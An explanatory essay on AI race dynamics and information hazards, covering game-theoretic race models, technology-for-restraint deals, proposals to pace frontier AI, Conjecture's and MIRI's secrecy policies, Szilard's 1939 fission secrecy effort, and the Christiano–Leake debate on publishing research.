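*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

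A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with enmity 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by choosing anything below 0.5. It would do so, since a 49% chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3. The second team then can't win even with no precautions, but the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

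With a gap of Δ and enmity of *e*, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, the same gap of 0.3 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.6, because the second team would be more willing to let it win.

The paper's formulas give the chance of disaster for two teams under different assumptions about what they know:

| Maximum capability μ | Enmity *e* | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
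|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is always safest, but a real lab knows roughly how capable it is, so the last two columns matter more. Learning about rivals raises the danger in the first two rows but makes the race safer in the third, where differences in capability count for less and enmity is moderate. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes large risks in case its rival is strong, and these are unnecessary if the rival is weak too.

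The information in this model is about how strong a rival is, not how it trains its AI systems. A lab reveals information about its strength when it tells the Frontier Model Forum about a dangerous new capability. METR revealed the same kind of information about Anthropic when it published its estimate of the company's pace.

Sharing a technique would instead change the gap. If the teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, a technique that helps the second team narrow the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 also lowers the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.1. Giving the technique to the leader, and widening the gap to 0.5, would raise the leader's safety to 0.5. By this reasoning, a discoverer should hesitate to help a careful lab that is behind. However, the model does not include timing, so it leaves out the harm of a dangerous system being built sooner. It also holds enmity fixed, although Armstrong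 and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could reduce enmity by building trust.

The result depends largely on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead improves a competitor's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. Rivals then compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and cut their precautions if they learn that they are close. In this model, the race is safer overall when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless a small lead is nearly decisive.

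It is uncertain whether small leads in AI are decisive. They have not been so far, since rivals overtook Fable 5.1 within about three months. They would matter much more if a model could greatly speed up building its successor.

### Trading technology for restraint

In these races, nobody can make a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a deal that two competing countries might keep without any authority to enforce it. The country that is behind stops its research toward transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to settle the competition. In exchange, the leader shares other AI discoveries.

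Under the deal, the lagging country pauses its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final, transformative discovery for itself. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, the deal ends permanently and both countries race.

Both countries can gain from sharing. The leader is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. Accidents are also less common, because only one country tries out new designs and the other receives those that have already worked.

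The deal often depends on the size of the gap. In one example, measured in discoveries, it holds only if the laggard is exactly two behind:

| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts | Shares | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would accept | Keeps its discoveries, because the laggard is little threat | Race |

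The range of gaps at which a deal works depends on the assumptions. If ordinary AI discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without a deal, and if they are worth too much, no deal works at any gap. High stakes can make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing in the example from 4 to 1, the leader had so little to fear from a race that it wouldn't share at any gap.

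A leader could offer money instead of technology, but the laggard would fall further behind each year until the leader no longer needed to pay. A laggard that foresaw this might refuse the deal from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race. In some versions of the model, the deal holds even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research.

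The closest historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Some historians doubt that this exchange was the treaty's purpose. Stafford and Trager reply that countries capable of building a bomb insisted on it as a condition of joining.

AI labs would find such a deal harder to define. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched uranium, but the coding skill that helps an AI model fix bugs in a browser also helps it design its successor. If one American company stopped its research in return for a competitor's technology, antitrust authorities might well treat this as an illegal agreement not to compete.

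The deal also does little to delay the transformative AI. In the example, the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one, so the leader working alone would take 25 periods on average. A race would bring that date forward only to the extent that the laggard caught up. Any safety benefit would have to come from how the leader behaves once it has no rival chasing it. Stafford and Trager expect less pressure to cut corners, but their model doesn't include spending on safety.

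### Pacing the Frontier

Slowing the leader as well would take an agreement that binds every lab. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan, 2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

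The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated.

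One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. In September, five state legislators went further in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all frontier labs to immediately negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

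Agreed limits would require labs to reveal how much computing power they are using and for what. This could be risky, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, labs that learn they are closely matched may cut their precautions. But the labs in that model can't make agreements. Stafford and Trager point out that when competitors can make them, information also lets each side catch the other cheating. Disclosure could therefore make a race more dangerous if there are no limits, but it could also make an agreed slowdown more stable.

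### Mutual transparency

The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, has made the most ambitious proposal for mutual disclosure. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its plan to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. *AI 2040 transparency plan* sets out the version of transparency the group prefers. The United States and China would limit the pace of AI development, and nearly all frontier research, including code and training methods, would become public at once, but model weights would stay secret.

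This would give rivals the information that a discoverer worried about acceleration wants to keep from them. But the group argues that a lab looks for better methods largely to get ahead of its competitors, and has less reason to do so if they see every method immediately. Its example is AI that reasons in a form people can't read. Many researchers think this would make models harder to monitor, but each lab has an incentive to work on it in case another does. With full transparency, a lab could see that nobody else was trying, and would gain no lasting advantage by trying first.

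Rivals would also make good inspectors because, as a METR employee writes in *Total research transparency would be nice*, researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to object when a lab does something dangerous. For its report on four companies, METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered for safety, and it couldn't ask open questions such as how a company trains its models.

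The group also considered keeping the research inside guarded data centres, where American and Chinese auditors could see it and approve redacted reports. It roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full transparency, 47% with these filtered reports, and 14% if the researchers couldn't leave or communicate with the outside. The group says it has no expertise in security, so the exact figures mean little. But the drop from 67% to 47% is small because researchers would still go home knowing the methods, and a private exchange between labs would have the same weakness.

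The proposal depends on the limit on pace. Without one, publishing every method would speed up the labs that lacked it, and competition would still push them to use what they learned. The METR employee doubts that companies would willingly give up such valuable secrets, or that the United States would give up so much of its lead over China, and expects a more limited system built on outside auditors. In either case, if the labs share their methods first and the talks about pace then fail, they can't take the methods back.

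## Telling almost no one, or telling everyone

A researcher who has to decide this month whether to share a finding can't wait for rival labs to agree on limits. If she also can't find readers who could use the finding to make AI safer but not to build it faster, she can still tell almost no one, or publish and hope that what everyone else learns outweighs the help she gives the labs.

### Conjecture's rules for secrets

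In 2022, the London AI company Conjecture published its internal rules for handling findings that would bring advanced AI closer. The company worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and expected this work to turn up ways of making AI more capable. Conjecture wanted to keep such findings from everyone who didn't need them, even legitimate readers, because each person who knows a secret might pass it on.

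Every project has one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Everyone on the project, and the coordinator |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as another safety organisation | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | – |

The coordinator (initially the chief executive, Connor Leahy) has access to every secret and private project and settles doubtful cases. New work that could conceivably make AI more capable starts out secret. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse.

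Within Conjecture, only staff who need to know a secret are told it. The discoverer of the cheaper training technique could tell other colleagues that she was working on something secret, but nothing more. Ideally they wouldn't know how many secret projects there were. Conjecture prefers staff to share secrets by talking instead of writing, and warns them against bragging to romantic partners. It fires anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior managers.

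Conjecture justifies the short lists by calculating the chance that 30 people all keep the company's secrets. The same calculation for a list of five shows how much a short list helps:

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 5 keep it | All 30 keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

The calculation treats each person as an independent risk and ignores time. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret for one year, the chance that five people all keep it for three years is 0.95^15, or 46%. This is less discouraging for an acceleration hazard than for a weapon recipe, because a leak after two years still leaves rivals without the technique for those two years, unless they found it themselves. However, the coordinator is a weak point because he is on every list and could expose everything.

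Conjecture also treats some public knowledge as sensitive. If a published technique makes training faster, staff aren't allowed to reveal that the company has used it or is even interested in it. A rival may have read the same paper and ignored it, and learning of Conjecture's interest would give it a reason to look again. Navaie's public log of restrictions could create the same idea hazard.

Conjecture designed the rules to prevent accidents, and left protection against spies to other policies. It also expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on people. Since stressed or isolated people are more likely to reveal secrets, it considered giving everyone some work that wasn't secret.

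### Szilard and the German physicists

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep findings from expert readers because he feared German nuclear physicists, who were among the best in the world and would have passed any test of scientific credentials. *New report* (2015) announced a study of Szilard as a possible source of lessons for advanced AI, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on alignment.

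That January, physicists in America learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, those could split more nuclei in a chain reaction that might power a bomb. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked his colleague Enrico Fermi to keep research on chain reactions secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!", as Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Both men thought they were being cautious, but to Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the possibility was real and preparing for it.

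On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris. By his own account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the subject privately and publish nothing if they found that fission released neutrons. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Weeks passed without a cable, and the Paris team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

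Szilard and his friends then cabled a fuller plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts, so the plan vetted readers by country. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate despite his doubts.

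Joliot-Curie refused, for several reasons that Weart describes. He believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. The team also wanted credit for its discoveries, partly to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees. The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal simply to one American letter that had already appeared in print, apparently because its authors sent it in before everyone had joined the agreement.

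The French, Bohr and Fermi also doubted that papers circulating in several countries would stay out of German hands. Later events gave their doubts some support, since within fifteen months Germany had occupied Denmark and much of France, two of the four countries on Szilard's list.

In April 1939, the Paris team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Within days, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives. Physicists kept publishing fairly freely for about another year.

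### How physicists kept the later secrets

By the spring of 1940, Britain and France were at war with Germany, and French physicists no longer needed persuading that secrecy mattered. In April, the American physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication. It could work because nearly all important American physics papers went through John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. The field was also small enough that Szilard could approach many of its leading researchers personally. Today, an AI researcher can post a paper online without asking an editor, and the frontier labs have no common enemy that would persuade them all to stop publishing.

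Even among physicists, secrecy did not prevent independent discovery. One of the unpublished findings Weart lists is that a nuclear reactor would work if someone could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons. By February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all worked this out.

The best-known secret was that graphite would work as a moderator, which Fermi and Herbert Anderson found at Columbia University. Szilard wanted to withhold their measurement, and George Pegram, a senior physicist there, decided against publishing it. In the popular version of the story, this decision denied Germany the bomb. Walther Bothe measured graphite for the Germans in January 1941 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no American figure to check his result against, so they turned to heavy water, which was very scarce.

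Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute much of this. They agree that Bothe misjudged pure carbon, but find that he was right about the graphite Germany could make. It contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any graphite Fermi's team considered. By their recalculation, the effective absorption per carbon nucleus in Bothe's sample was 7.7 millibarns (a unit for how readily nuclei capture neutrons), compared with 4.1 for the best American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon.

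An American measurement could have shown Bothe that his sample was impure, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron without American help a few months later. Germany would still have needed purer raw material to use that knowledge. The Americans had an exceptionally clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Withholding the measurement may have delayed Germany by some months, but the lack of good coke was probably the greater obstacle. Restricting a rival's chips similarly exploits its dependence on foreign supplies.

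Withholding research also revealed that secret work was under way. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new, non-secret research remained. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

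### MIRI's closed research

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new results inside the organisation unless it had a specific reason to release them. It was looking for basic concepts that would let researchers think clearly about how to direct a very capable AI. Nate Soares announced the policy in *2018 Update* and explained why even such abstract work might be an acceleration hazard.

He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so users can see how large an error might be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to spread a finding like that widely. Probability theory alone doesn't enable a computer to recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the invention of machine learning systems that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of finding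 it would make, and the consequences might take years to appear.

Soares also thought secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared without a deliberate decision. There they could have an idea first and consider its risks later.

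He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors that its work was worth funding. Researchers elsewhere would also no longer benefit from its results. On balance, he still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's own work considerably.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. The failure is weak evidence against secrecy, since most attempts at a new foundation for AI would probably fail even if the research were public. MIRI later explained that it had made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023 because it had lost hope that technical research would succeed in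 time.

### Lost criticism and repeated work

Secrecy made the failure less useful to others. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some research areas, nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out. A researcher with a similar idea might spend two years repeating a failed project.

Thomas Kwa joined a small team working with Soares at MIRI in September 2022. In an online dialogue, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he says Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas even from the team, because Soares thought the ideas were close to insights that would make AI more capable. Before sharing a thought of their own, team members had to work out how much of it came from Soares, which discouraged them from sharing anything.

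The team eventually discussed its work with an outside researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. But another team member, Jeremy Gillen, found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months there than in any other part of his life, though he agreed that the project had not solved any part of alignment.

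Kwa later estimated the risk the team had been guarding against. He thought there was about a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking would help build more capable AI. In that case, he gave it a 15% chance of spreading to the wider field if the team was careful and a 50% chance if they talked to many people. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2% with caution and 7.5% without it, so on these very rough numbers, caution reduced the risk by about five percentage points. Whether that reduction was worth months of misdirected work depends on how bad the acceleration would have been and how likely the project was to succeed.

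*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), an essay by an alignment researcher, argues that secrecy also makes people overestimate their ideas. The author had often heard of a supposedly dangerous idea, then learned the details and found that machine learning researchers had published it years earlier, with mixed results. People who think an idea is too dangerous to pursue have little reason to search the literature for it. Claiming to have a dangerous idea also brings prestige, because it makes someone seem clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim.

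A discoverer can easily avoid some of this. She should search published papers before deciding that she has a secret, which she can do without telling anyone what she has found. But she can't learn from those papers that a dozen students tried the idea and gave up, because researchers rarely publish failures.

According to the essay, consulting a small circle of trusted experts would help but probably wouldn't be enough. The experts would soon have too many ideas to judge, and most future insights will probably come from people who aren't yet in the circle. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his first great discoveries, and he could hardly have made them if a few professors had kept physics to themselves.

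The author would restrict a finding only if it meets four conditions:

- It improves AI's capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at a leading machine learning conference.
- Experiments show that it works on real systems at scale.
- The field doesn't reasonably know it already.
- It has no implications for safety.

The essay concedes that someone who found a way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep quiet about it. The same would probably be true of the technique that halves training costs, once someone had tested it at scale. It would not be true of a tool for tracing training rewards, because the tool has an obvious use in safety, even if it also helped a lab build better models.

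The second condition is hard for a discoverer without much computing power to meet. She may be unable to run a large enough test, and if she publishes the idea because she can't prove that it works, a frontier lab can run the test itself. Requiring evidence would prevent many false alarms, but it would also lead people to publish some untested ideas that turn out to matter.

### Christiano's case for publishing measurements

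Openness is easier to justify when the finding measures what AI can do. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that publishing such measurements reduces risk even though it may speed up AI. The centre's evaluation team, which later became METR, was then deciding how much to publish about language model agents, systems that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. Christiano wanted it to release more, including test tasks, detailed results, and small design improvements that it couldn't easily separate from the results.

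His main argument is that people outside frontier labs would learn more from a published test than the labs would. People who build language models already have a good sense of their strengths and weaknesses from using them every day, while legislators, journalists and researchers in other fields don't. A government, for example, may learn that it needs to act sooner. Labs also benefit when a measurement corrects an underestimate of a model's abilities, since they might otherwise protect a dangerous model too weakly.

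Christiano acknowledged two ways measurements could speed up AI development. Impressive results might attract investment, and a clear account of a model's weaknesses might help researchers see what to fix. But he thought the developers pushing hardest were already limited by factors such as the supply of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would speed up their work less and less.

He also argued that progress today uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. He guessed that for each day better agents sped up AI, the world would get half a day back later, though he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. A day gained later would be worth more (at least twice as much, he guessed), because researchers could study more powerful systems and governments would take them more seriously.

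If a later day is worth two present ones, a world that loses one day now and regains half a day later breaks even, because 0.5 × 2 = 1. If it regains nothing, it loses the full day. If it regains 0.9 of a day, it gains the equivalent of 0.8 of a present day overall. This is why Christiano was unsure whether speeding up agents was harmful at all.

He estimated that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, but called this a "wild guess". Nobody has measured either the benefits or the harm. One of his assumptions is also out of date. He expected early work on agents to use up easy improvements, partly because companies were investing so little in them. Agents now write much of the labs' own code, and by his reasoning, accelerating a field with heavy investment slows later progress less.

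The argument about who learns the most doesn't depend on that assumption, but it applies only when the finding is a measurement. A lab that has tested its own model already knows roughly what an outside test will show. It may not know about a cheaper training technique, which a fast follower could use immediately but a legislator couldn't. Christiano attributed recent progress mainly to larger scale and more efficient models, and the technique would help with both. He also thought the argument about easy improvements was weaker for efficiency than for agents.

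METR's later work at Anthropic roughly followed this division, since the public learned the company's overall pace but not the redacted evidence behind it.

### Leake's case against publishing

Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, thinks people should stop publishing almost all ideas and research about AI, including most safety research. She argues that making a superintelligent AI safe is much harder than building one, and that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build one. Most people who use a public finding will therefore be building more powerful AI.

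Leake cares about which group finishes first. A finding that helps both may still do harm, so an author should ask whether it helps safety more than capability. She applies this test even to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because a lab that understands its model better can make it safer but also more capable.

Like Conjecture, she worries about drawing attention to published ideas. Some people object that labs already know these ideas, but she thinks the labs often haven't noticed their importance. She also doesn't accept that a small effect excuses publication, since the overall danger results from many small effects.

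Her test is sound, but it doesn't always favour silence. Take the earlier example, in which a dangerous system is 48 months away and technical safeguards are 60 months away. The author of a new safety method could keep it within a small group, where it would save one month of safety work, or publish it, which would save more time for both sides. With invented figures:

| Choice | Safety work saved | Capability work saved | Time without safeguards |
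|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 1 month | 0 months | 11 months |
| Publish, mostly useful for safety | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Publish, mostly useful for capability | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |

Publication is better in the second row even though it brings the dangerous system closer. Leake replies that the third row is far more common. She may be right about methods that change how labs train models. Her claim is less convincing for a test that looks for hidden flaws in a finished model, because a lab can use the results to decide not to release the model.

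Leake and Christiano disagree less about measurements than their conclusions suggest. Leake welcomes writing that helps people make better judgments or persuades developers that their work is dangerous, and a measurement showing that a model has become dangerous might do that. It might also persuade an investor to put another billion dollars into AI. Leake and Christiano would probably disagree about which response is more likely.

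She would prefer safety researchers to share their findings privately with trusted colleagues, but she says no system for this exists and advises them to keep their ideas to themselves until one does. She accepts that this makes alignment harder but thinks publishing would be worse. But for a finding like the reward-tracing tool, following her advice would remove nearly all of the safety benefit, because no lab would have the tool.
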